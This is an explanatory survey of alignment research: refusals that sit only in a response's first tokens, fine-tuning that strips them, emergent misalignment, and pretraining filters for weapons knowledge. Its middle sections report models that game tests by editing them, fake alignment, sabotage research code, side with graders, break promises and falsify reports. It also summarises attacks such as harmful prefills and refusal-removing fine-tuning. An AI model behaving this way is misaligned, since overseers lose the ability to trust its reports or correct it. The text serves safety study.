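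Goodfire's earlier *Probe-based data attribution* reached a similar result with a simpler detector. Removing the preference pairs that the detector flagged reduced harmful compliance in OLMo 2 7B by 63%. Swapping their labels, so that the rejected response became the preferred one, reduced it by 78%. As with Gemini, supplying a better example was more effective than deleting the bad one, although here deletion alone achieved most of the reduction. Preference pairs may be easier to filter because each one marks which behaviour to favour, while a fine-tuning response reflects the teacher's whole manner.

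Other faults were hard to correct. Preference training had taught the Llama model to flatter users who asked nonsensical physics questions, to invent web links on sensitive subjects, to recognise which test a question came from, and to write a peculiar kind of fan fiction that it had previously declined. The best intervention reduced all four on average, but only the fall in invented links was statistically reliable, and even those remained above their earlier level. Preference training still strengthened the fan-fiction tendency after the fan-fiction pairs were filtered out, probably because the supervised fine-tuning data contained many more similar stories.

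Corrections could also have side effects. When the team trained the model to use less bold type, it often used fewer tables and emoji as well, because the detectors responded to decorated text in general. Narrower detectors caused fewer side effects but removed less of the targeted behavior. Developers can therefore make a late correction quickly without being able to control exactly what it changes.

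The tracing depended on access to the data. Ai2, the institute behind Olmo, pointed out in September 2026 that Goodfire had used preference pairs, intermediate models, training recipes and tests that Ai2 had published. With these, an outside team could change one part of the process and compare the result with the official model. Most leading developers publish none of this. Users complained about ChatGPT's goblins, but only OpenAI could examine the reward that produced them.

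## How alignment added late is weakened or undone

Safety examples are a small part of post-training, and a model sees them only after trillions of tokens of ordinary text. What the model learns from them can be weakened or lost in several ways. It may affect only the start of a response, or later fine-tuning may erase it. The model may drift back towards its pretraining text, or reinforcement learning may give it new aims. Starting alignment earlier would help with only some of these failures, because several have little to do with timing.

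### Refusals that depend on the first few words

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested two small chat models, Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat and Google's Gemma 7B, on 330 harmful requests. Llama began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma began 96.7% with "I am unable". The paper also tested the base models, which have no safety training, by starting each of their responses with "I apologize, but I cannot". This reduced the share of harmful responses from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. A base model has already learned from its training text how refusals continue, so post-training can make it look safe just by making the opening words more likely.

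To find out whether post-training had done more than this, Qi and colleagues collected a harmful answer $y$ to each request $x$. At each position $k$ in the answer, they compared the chat model's probabilities for the next token with the base model's:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

Here $y_{<k}$ is the part of the harmful answer before position $k$. A large divergence means that post-training changed what the model would write next. In both model families, the divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model continued it much as the base model would have. Llama's chat model went on to produce harmful content 42.1% of the time when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time when given the first 40.

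The chance of a harmful answer is the product of two probabilities:

$$P(\text{harmful}) = P(\text{starts to comply}) \times P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{has started})$$

Suppose a base model starts to comply with half of harmful requests and, once it has started, gives a harmful answer 80% of the time. If training lowers the first probability to 0.1% but doesn't change the second, harmful answers fall from 40% to 0.08%, which looks excellent in a test. But an attack that gets the model past its opening words still succeeds 80% of the time.

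Qi and colleagues blame the training data, because people who write example responses never write a refusal that begins halfway through a harmful answer. Reinforcement learning doesn't correct this, because a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces the harmful openings that would be penalized.

Their remedy was to supply the missing examples. They took 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$, and trained Llama's chat model further on

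$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi(r \mid x, h_{\leq k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi(y' \mid x')\big]$$

with $\alpha = 0.2$. Half the time $k$ was zero, so the model learned an ordinary refusal. Otherwise $k$ was a random number from 1 to 100, and the model learned to break off a harmful answer after that many tokens. The second term uses harmless requests $x'$ with the model's own earlier responses $y'$, to keep its other behaviour the same. The extra training reduced the success of several kinds of attack:

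| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Response starts with 5 tokens of a harmful answer | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Response starts with 40 tokens of a harmful answer | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Disruptive text, found by automatic search, added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Unusual settings for choosing tokens | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model's win rate on AlpacaEval fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. The improvement was largest on the attacks most like the new training examples, and the automatic search still succeeded nearly a fifth of the time. But the repair came at the end of training and needed only 256 harmful requests, so late alignment can't be the main cause of the shallowness. A developer who taught refusals during pretraining with the same kind of examples could get the same weakness.

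Later work supports this. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard preference training with a version done in stages. Across three models, the staged version reduced the likelihood of unsafe text deep inside a response much more than the standard version did. Average suppression between tokens 20 and 100 was 9.0 with staged training and 3.3 with standard training. The staged version also made the models more resistant to attacks on the opening words of their responses.

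*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) gives a reason such repairs may be easy. The researchers inserted the marker that normally opens an assistant's turn into the middle of a response and examined the network's internal activity there. That activity clearly separated harmful responses from harmless ones, and the separation grew as the response went on. Activity at the response's ordinary tokens gave a much weaker signal. The models still carried information that a response was harmful long after they had stopped being likely to refuse, but that information no longer led them to stop.

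### How fine-tuning erodes refusals

Companies often fine-tune a finished chat model for their own purposes, and this can remove its refusals. Qi and colleagues trained Llama's chat model on 100 harmful requests with compliant answers. Its rate of harmful responses rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two parameter updates and to 87.9% after six. The updates changed the model's probabilities most at the first few tokens of a response, where safety training had also changed them most.

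Fine-tuning on harmless data can have the same effect, but milder. The researchers fine-tuned both chat models on three everyday tasks, then measured how often the models responded harmfully to harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, the rates were 1.5% for Llama and 1.8% for Gemma.

| Fine-tuning task | Llama, ordinary | Llama, constrained | Gemma, ordinary | Gemma, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
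| Summarising conversations | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Writing database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 1.7% |

Training a model to summarise conversations can unintentionally make it more willing to help with crimes. This is probably because summaries and database queries start directly with the answer, so the model learns to respond to any request that way. Training on the tasks that most harmed Llama hardly changed Gemma, although both models had learned to refuse in post-training. Late alignment may therefore make this damage possible, but it clearly doesn't determine how severe it will be.

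The constrained columns show the result of a different fine-tuning loss, which limits how far each token's probability can move from the original chat model's:

$$-\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t} \log \sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)$$

The effect is easiest to see in the size of the updates. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this loss multiplies the update for token $t$ by

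$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\!\left(-\beta_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\mathrm{aligned}}}\right)$$

At the start of fine-tuning the two models are the same and $w_t$ is 1. The researchers set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once fine-tuning has made a token ten times as likely, $w_t$ is about 0.02 if it is among the second to fifth tokens, but still 0.89 if it comes later. The model can therefore learn a new task while its opening words stay nearly fixed. Even after training on the 100 harmful examples, Llama's rate of harmful responses was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under ordinary fine-tuning. With the constraint, Llama's accuracy in mathematics was 37.4% instead of 41.7%, but Gemma's did not fall.

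This protection works only if whoever does the fine-tuning uses it. A company that fine-tunes its own model for customers can impose the loss on them, but anyone who has downloaded a model's parameters can ignore it. Developers can also keep mixing safety examples into later training, but this has the same limitation. The deeper refusals that Qi and colleagues trained with their 256 requests survived harmless fine-tuning better, but fine-tuning on harmful examples could still overcome them.

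Fine-tuning could still weaken alignment that was moved earlier, because it can also damage what a model learned in pretraining. InstructGPT, for example, scored lower on reading tests after fine-tuning. Moving alignment earlier might help if it gave the model far more examples in far more settings, so that a narrow set of new data disturbed less of what the model had learned.

### The argument that models return to their pretraining

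Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that further training pushes an aligned model back towards what it learned from its pretraining text, because there is so much more of that text than alignment data. They call this tendency elasticity. The erosion could instead be simple forgetting, in which new data overwrites whatever it happens to affect, without pushing the model in a particular direction.

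The argument treats a language model as a method of compressing text. A good code stores a token of probability $p$ in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a token with a probability of one half takes one bit and a token with a probability of one in a thousand takes about ten. Lowering the next-token loss therefore means compressing the text better. A model with a limited number of parameters can't compress everything perfectly, and it saves the most bits by fitting the largest dataset.

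To make this exact, Ji and colleagues represent each dataset as a tree of possible token sequences. They assume that a model captures the tree perfectly down to a certain depth and that larger models reach deeper. When a model compresses several datasets together, the probabilities in the combined tree are averages weighted by size:

$$p^{D} = \frac{\sum_i |D_i|\, p^{D_i}}{\sum_i |D_i|}$$

Let $D_1$ be the pretraining data, $D_2$ the much smaller alignment data, and $D_3$ a still smaller set of fine-tuning data that disturbs the model. Let $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ measure how well the model compresses $D_1$ and $D_2$, on a scale that makes the two comparable. The central theorem is

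$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad l = \frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|}, \qquad k = \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}$$

where $\Theta$ means equal up to a constant factor. Adding a little disturbing data changes the model's fit to the alignment data about $k$ times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the ratio of pretraining to post-training tokens gives a $k$ of about 130. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end. The same force acts on both, and the weaker spring stretches further.

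The theorem rests on strong assumptions. One is that the sequences in each dataset follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few are very common and most are rare. Ji and colleagues name this as the main theoretical limitation of their work. The theorem also ignores the order of training, because it describes a model trained on all three datasets together. This is a more serious problem for any conclusion about timing. In practice order matters a great deal, since a small set of examples can turn a base model into an assistant when the model is trained on them last. If the theorem is right, alignment is fragile because there is so little alignment data, and it would be just as fragile if the model saw the same small dataset first.

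The experiments tested two predictions. One was that a model moves back towards its pretrained state more easily than away from it. The researchers fine-tuned three Llama base models on three datasets and saved each model at three points during training. They then trained later versions on the responses of earlier ones, and vice versa. Training back towards an earlier version gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons. For Llama 2 7B on general instructions, the loss was 0.167 when training the third version towards the first and 0.235 in the other direction. Some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two directions also use different texts, so part of the gap may come from the earlier versions' responses being easier to predict.

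The other prediction was that a more thoroughly aligned model loses its alignment faster when it is then trained in the opposite direction. Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. They did the same with positive and negative film reviews. Models given more of the initial training scored higher at first, then dropped faster and ended lower. The decline later slowed, which the researchers take as a sign that the models were approaching their pretrained state.

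They repeated this test with Qwen models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, and with versions of the small model TinyLlama saved after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. The first drop was steeper in larger models and in those pretrained on more tokens. If this trend held for the largest models, alignment would become more fragile as models grew.

Both results have other explanations. Larger models often learn more from the same number of examples, so a few hundred unsafe answers may teach them more. Springer and colleagues found that a model about the size of TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, became more sensitive to fine-tuning of any kind over roughly the same range of pretraining. A faster fall in a safety score also doesn't show that the model is returning to its pretrained behavior, since a model can become unsafe in ways that its base version never was. Ji and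 colleagues leave measuring how elasticity changes with size to future work.

Training after pretraining is also no longer reliably small. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, writes that reinforcement learning now uses more computing than pretraining on balance. His example is Beam, a model that Reflection AI pretrained on 6,144 processors for under four weeks, then trained with reinforcement learning on about 10,500 processors for four weeks. During reinforcement learning, the model made more than 100 million attempts at tasks. If these attempts were as long as Olmo 3's, they came to over a trillion tokens. Most such training teaches models to complete tasks, and little of it concerns values. By the logic of elasticity, two much larger bodies of training can now weaken the effect of a small alignment dataset, and reinforcement learning may change the model in directions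 that pretraining never did.

### Narrow training that changes a model's character

Training after alignment can also teach a model kinds of bad behavior that aren't in the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The examples contained nothing about ethics or AI. Yet on selected questions unrelated to programming, the model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans.

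In a control experiment, the users in the training data asked for insecure code for a computer security class. Fine-tuning on the same code then didn't produce the broad misconduct, so the code alone wasn't responsible. The difference lay in what each response implied about its author. Somebody who secretly gives a beginner dangerous code is probably malicious in other ways too, and the persona selection model predicts this kind of inference.

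The effect varies across questions, and some of this variation can be predicted before the bad training starts. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' internal activity as they processed the test questions, before any narrow fine-tuning, and used it to predict how well aligned the answers to particular questions would be afterwards. They also varied how the learning rate changed during fine-tuning, looking for a model that learned the narrow task equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere, and found no strong example. These results suggest that earlier training influences how a model generalises from bad data, but they don't yet show that a developer could use earlier training to prevent the damage.

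A developer would notice 6,000 examples of sabotaged code, but reward hacking is harder to avoid because the model finds the bad behaviour by itself. Reward hacking means getting a high reward without doing the task as intended, for instance by changing the tests that check a program. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied it in programming environments that Anthropic had used to train real models. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, through synthetic documents or prompts, and then applied reinforcement learning. The model learned to cheat, and also began to cooperate with malicious users, pretend to be aligned and try to sabotage research code.

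The team then applied standard RLHF safety training. The model behaved well in tests that resembled the chat prompts of that training, but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Adding alignment last clearly failed in this case, although more varied safety training worked better. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable also helped. The model still learned to cheat, but much less of the wider misconduct followed, presumably because cheating with permission is weak evidence of a dishonest character. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that later research has found undesirable generalisation even with this method.

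MacDiarmid's team made cheating more likely than normal by supplying information about how to cheat and choosing environments where cheating was possible. The experiment shows what can follow once a model learns to cheat in realistic training, but it doesn't measure how often that happens.

### Measuring whether a model works for its grader

A model can earn high rewards by aiming for what its developer intended or by aiming for whatever its grader will reward. The two behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developer intended. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found a way to tell them apart by changing what a model believes about its grader.

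They fine-tuned one copy of a model on synthetic documents in which the grader prefers, say, double quotation marks in code while users prefer single ones. A second copy learned the reverse. Each belief took about 4,600 documents, or 10 million tokens. The documents described only what each party preferred and never showed a model acting on it, so the model had no behaviour to imitate. If $R(G_f, U_{\neg f})$ is how often the first copy uses feature $f$, and $R(G_{\neg f}, U_f)$ is how often the second copy does, the measure is

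$$\Delta_f = \operatorname{logit} R(G_f, U_{\neg f}) - \operatorname{logit} R(G_{\neg f}, U_f), \qquad \operatorname{logit} p = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Rates of 80% and 20% give a value of 2.8. A positive value means the model sides with its grader, and a negative value means it sides with users.

The documents had to give the two parties opposed preferences. In early trials, they described only one party, and models inferred that the others agreed with it. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style and inferred that the leadership must support the law. With opposed preferences, the method usually identified whom a model had been trained to please. The exception was a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests.

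The team applied the method to four versions of o3, saved during a reinforcement-learning run that trained capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 programming tests, the later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. This increase was clear on two of the four main tests, and results were mixed on the other two. The models' choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little.

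Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool and then found that it couldn't finish its task without it. The documents claimed either that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse:

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
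|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's 87% was close to its rate before it read any of the documents. It became honest when it believed honesty would be rewarded, even though the same documents said OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, showed the same pattern. A model like this could pass a safety test because it expects the test to reward good conduct, but behave differently when it expects no grader.

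Training that directly rewarded cheating had a stronger effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, supplied a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to pass programming tests by editing the tests. On one coding feature, the average shift towards the grader was 33 percentage points for the original model and 86 for this version. For a similar pair of Kimi K2.5 models, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

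Traces of reward-seeking also appear in released models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, where a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes in which neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

The o3 result comes from a single run, and Højmark's team did not test the version that OpenAI released. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, was a first attempt to reproduce the result in another model. It compared Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning and found no such effect. Olmo's reinforcement learning was small by industry standards, which could explain the difference. Højmark and colleagues also warn that they had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably, so a null result on a new model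 may mean only that the model didn't absorb the beliefs. There is good evidence that heavy reinforcement learning made one model more attentive to its grader, but no good estimate yet of how common this is.

### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tries to replace verbal arguments about such changes with measurements. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes mathematically which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more or less common. Variety in training may be one such pressure, as *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

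Training in many environments can favor a general strategy over local tricks that start out more likely. Suppose the odds of a model using a strategy rise tenfold for every 100 training steps in which the strategy succeeds. A local trick works in only one environment and starts with odds of 1 to 100. Working out what the grader wants succeeds in every environment but starts with odds of 1 to 1,000,000. After 1,000 steps in a single environment, the odds of both have grown by the same factor, so the local trick's odds are still 10,000 times higher. If the same 1,000 steps are spread evenly over ten environments, each local trick gets only 100 steps and its odds rise to 1 to 10. The general strategy succeeds in all 1,000, and its odds rise to 10,000 to 1.

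The toy model in *Physics of RL* gives a similar result. Enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant, however unlikely it is at the start. The variety needed rises as the starting probability falls, and plotting one against the other on logarithmic scales gives roughly a straight line.

The calculation above leaves out other strategies that transfer, besides reward-seeking. Careful reasoning and checking one's work help in almost every environment, so varied training should favour them too. It should also favour honest effort, as long as the graders reward it. Variety becomes dangerous when many environments have flawed graders and attending to the grader earns more reward than doing the task.

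### What an earlier start could change

Reinforcement learning starts from whatever habits the model already has. Geodesic, a research group, uses toy models to study how much this starting point matters, and one of its themes is that habits which are already common grow fastest. The standard formula for reinforcement learning on a choice among several strategies shows the effect. If the model picks strategy $i$ with probability $p_i$, each step changes that strategy's score $z_i$ in proportion to

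$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i} = p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

where $r_i$ is the strategy's reward and $\bar r$ is the average reward. Suppose a model solves a task honestly 10% of the time, solves it by studying the grader 1% of the time and otherwise fails. Both successful strategies earn 1, so the average is 0.11. The honest strategy's score then rises by 0.089 and the other's by 0.0089, ten times less. An advantage at the start becomes a larger one.

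This is the best case for teaching values before reinforcement learning, but it depends on both strategies earning the same reward. If studying the grader earns more reward, for example because the tests have gaps, a long enough run can still make it the more common strategy, and starting with an honest model only delays the change. Values taught early therefore still need graders that don't reward cheating.

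Teaching values before reinforcement learning also doesn't require putting them into pretraining. Geodesic's starting point includes everything the model learned in pretraining, midtraining and the first round of supervised fine-tuning, so a developer could improve it at any of these stages.

One advantage of putting alignment after reinforcement learning is that less training follows that could undo it. But if the model has already learned to pursue high grades, safety training may teach it only what this particular grader rewards. Its conduct would then improve wherever it expected to be graded, while its aims stayed the same. Højmark and colleagues cite an experiment in which training against deception generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

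## Keeping dangerous knowledge out of pretraining data

Refusal training makes a model unlikely to explain how to make a virus more dangerous, but leaves the knowledge in place. Companies often add classifiers that screen requests and responses, but Anthropic acknowledges that such protections "don't change the knowledge stored in the underlying model". With filtering, developers remove text on a dangerous subject before pretraining so that the model never acquires the related abilities, and use post-training to govern the ones it does have.

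The difference matters most for open-weight models. Anyone can download their parameters, switch off the classifiers, and quickly remove the refusals by fine-tuning, as Qi's team did with Llama. Teaching a model knowledge it never learned should be harder, but researchers disagree about how much.

### How a filter works

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) describe a complete filter for text related to biological weapons in *Deep Ignorance*. Most of them worked at EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, or the UK government's AI Security Institute.

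The researchers first had to define which knowledge to remove. Testing for real weapons knowledge would itself be dangerous, so they used the facts covered by WMDP-Bio as a stand-in. Experts wrote this multiple-choice test about biology that is related to such weapons but harmless in itself. The researchers had 24,453 papers on these subjects as examples of what to remove, and 66,360 on general biology as examples of what to keep.

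Next, a language model extracted technical terms from the target papers, and 6,178 of them went into a blocklist after further checks. A simple program that used little compute then flagged every document containing at least two of the blocklisted terms. It flagged 8.42% of the 410 million pretraining documents, and the rest needed no further review.

A small language model, fine-tuned as a classifier on about 198,000 labelled documents, can then re-examine the flagged documents. It reads each document in pieces and estimates the probability that each piece is about the target subject. If any piece scores above a chosen threshold, the filter removes the whole document. A threshold of 0.5 removed 2.02% of the documents meant for midtraining. The team chose a lower threshold of 0.0105 for its main experiments, which removed about 5%, because it preferred losing harmless text to missing dangerous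 text.

The last step is to replace what the filter removed. Otherwise the filtered model would train on less text, especially scientific text, which could lower its scores for reasons unrelated to the dangerous subject. The team filled the gap in the midtraining data with documents that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared. It also repeated a little of the data, so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens. Even the most compute-intensive version of the filter added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

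### Why filters remove useful text

Recall is the share of dangerous documents that a filter removes, and precision is the share of removed documents that are dangerous:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{dangerous documents removed}}{\text{all dangerous documents}}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{dangerous documents removed}}{\text{all documents removed}}$$

High precision is hard to reach when dangerous text is rare. Suppose one in a thousand of 400 million documents is dangerous. A blocklist flags 98% of the dangerous documents, but also 8% of the harmless ones. A classifier then checks the flagged documents and removes 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the harmless ones. Together, the two filters remove about 350,000 dangerous documents and 3.2 million harmless ones, so only about 10% of the removed documents are dangerous.

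| Filter | Dangerous documents removed | Dangerous documents missed | Harmless documents removed | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist only | 392,000 | 8,000 | 31,968,000 | 98% | 1.2% |
| Blocklist, then classifier | 352,800 | 47,200 | 3,196,800 | 88% | 9.9% |

The blocklist alone removes about 80 harmless documents for every dangerous one. Adding the classifier saves nearly 29 million harmless documents but lets through 39,000 more dangerous ones. The harmless documents lost are those that most resemble the dangerous ones, such as papers on vaccines or reports of disease outbreaks.

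On labelled test documents, O'Brien's blocklist had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44%. That precision may not hold for ordinary web text, because more than a third of the test documents were on the target subject. In the real pretraining data, the blocklist flagged about nine times as many documents as the full filter removed at a threshold of 0.5, so most of what the blocklist removed on its own was probably harmless.

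### Two tests of document filtering

O'Brien and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered data. They didn't trust the original WMDP-Bio scores, because choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the questions right. In one version of the test, they dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. In another, they compared the probability that the model gave to each answer separately, without listing the options. Random guessing scores 25% on both versions.

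| Filter | Biology test, options listed | Biology test, answers scored separately | Average on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist only, throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist in pretraining, blocklist and classifier in midtraining | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answers were scored separately. They still did better than guessing when the options were listed, possibly because they had learned general tricks for multiple-choice questions. General ability hardly changed. The apparent gain in the last row comes almost entirely from one test, in which the model predicts the final word of a passage.

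The filtered models also withstood fine-tuning far better than models with post-training safeguards, which typically fail within a few hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues report substantial resistance through 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of text on the target subject. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity on dangerous subjects.

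The team also tried teaching the model false biology. They had a language model rewrite the target papers with errors and mixed the altered versions into midtraining. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and fine-tuning the filtered models on such documents often raised their scores on the biology test. The researchers suspect that the models became familiar with biological concepts from the documents without forming a coherent set of false beliefs.

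*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic experiment on filtering text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. The team compared six kinds of classifier by F1 score, $2PR/(P+R)$, which is high only when precision $P$ and recall $R$ are both high. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a written description of harmful content, scored 0.96 but cost too much to run on the whole pretraining set. The team instead used a much smaller fine-tuned model, which scored 0.94.

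A model trained on data filtered by the two classifiers in sequence did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data, even though combining the classifiers should have given a better filter. Chen and colleagues think this may be because the classifiers were scored on documents written by language models, which differ from real web pages. A developer therefore has to train models on the filtered data to see whether a filter works, rather than rely on its classifier score alone.

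With the chosen filter, accuracy on the weapons questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, the filter removed a third of what the model scored above chance:

$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} \approx 0.33$$

Scores on prose, code, mathematics, natural science and general knowledge didn't fall significantly. The drop of 2.9 points looks small partly because the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance, so filtering removed a third of its above-chance score. O'Brien's gentler filter removed half of the above-chance score when the answer options were listed. Chen and colleagues left open whether fine-tuning would restore the lost knowledge.

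### Filtering single tokens

If 50 tokens of a 1,000-token news article concern a dangerous subject, a document filter must either lose 950 useful tokens or keep all 50 dangerous ones. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) avoid this choice by filtering individual tokens. Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, because their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities.

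A small classifier judged each token from the text on both sides of it, because a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. Rathi and Radford then tried two treatments. One, loss masking, lets the model read the medical tokens but takes them out of the next-token loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $m_t$ is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other, so the model isn't trained to predict medical tokens. The other treatment, removal, also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the token isn't in the model's input either.

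The researchers measured the effect of filtering by how much compute an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained with token removal only matched an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. For document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. Both methods worked better as models grew. Models trained on filtered data scored close to chance on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly reduced the models' knowledge of biology but had no noticeable effect on more distant subjects.

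One worry about filtering is that a model may need to know a subject to recognise when to refuse. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. The document-filtered model refused both kinds at similar rates. Telling familiar text from unfamiliar text may be enough for this task, but it isn't enough for finer rules. The filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer who wanted refusals in only one of these fields would have trouble.

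The classifier doesn't have to be perfect, but even a small rise in its error rate made filtering much less effective when the researchers deliberately switched some of its labels. Lowering the threshold to remove more text can compensate, and large enough models can relearn most of the lost useful material from what remains. But the lower threshold also reduced performance on other subjects. The favourable trend with model size might reverse, because a very capable model could learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses.

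### Knowledge in removable modules

Filtering pretraining data withholds knowledge from every user, including virologists who need it. A developer could train one model for the public and others for approved specialists, but each would need its own pretraining run. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues at AE Studio, a technology company, collaborated with Anthropic and tried to produce several such models from a single run (*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, 2026).

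The gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) method adds a small group of extra neurons to every layer for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology text, it uses both its general parameters and the virology module to predict the next token. Training sometimes updates only the module, so most of the virology knowledge ends up there, and deleting the module removes it. Training on general text sometimes activates a random module so that the model works well whichever modules the developer later keeps.

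In the main test, an 800-million-parameter model was trained on 16 billion tokens of general text, with about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Deleting modules removed knowledge nearly as well as filtering the data did, and performance on general text stayed close to that of a model trained on everything. The deleted knowledge was about as hard to restore by fine-tuning as it was in a filtered model. Comparing five combinations of subjects took five training runs with filtering but only one with GRAM, whose four modules allow $2^4 = 16$ combinations.

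LoRA, an older technique that trains small add-ons for a filtered model, did about as well in this test. But performance fell on every subject when the team switched on all the LoRA add-ons together, whereas GRAM's modules worked well in combination. When half the data lacked labels, deleting a GRAM module also removed more dangerous knowledge than filtering did. Filtering leaves unlabelled dangerous text in the training data, so the model learns from it as usual. GRAM keeps all modules active for unlabelled text, and the relevant module still absorbed much of the dangerous knowledge.

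The results held from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and the gap between kept and deleted subjects widened as models grew. That gap is measured relative to a model trained on all the data. In absolute terms, larger models were still better at the deleted subjects than smaller ones, so a good relative score doesn't show that a large model is safe. Roland and colleagues also haven't worked out how to fine-tune a GRAM model into an assistant. A developer who releases the parameters would have to delete the sensitive modules first.

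### The protein-model study

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, tested how long the effects of filtering last in models that use the ESM-2 design. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute and several universities and research groups. Protein language models learn from protein sequences much as language models learn from text, but they fill in hidden parts of a sequence instead of predicting what comes next. Scientists use them to predict how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually release them openly, and somebody could misuse them to help design a dangerous pathogen.

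The researchers pretrained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on about 315 billion tokens each. Their broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8% of the entries. The narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, which made up 0.11%. At 650 million parameters, the broadest filter impaired the prediction of viral sequences about 1.6 times as much as the narrowest, although it removed 42 times as many entries.

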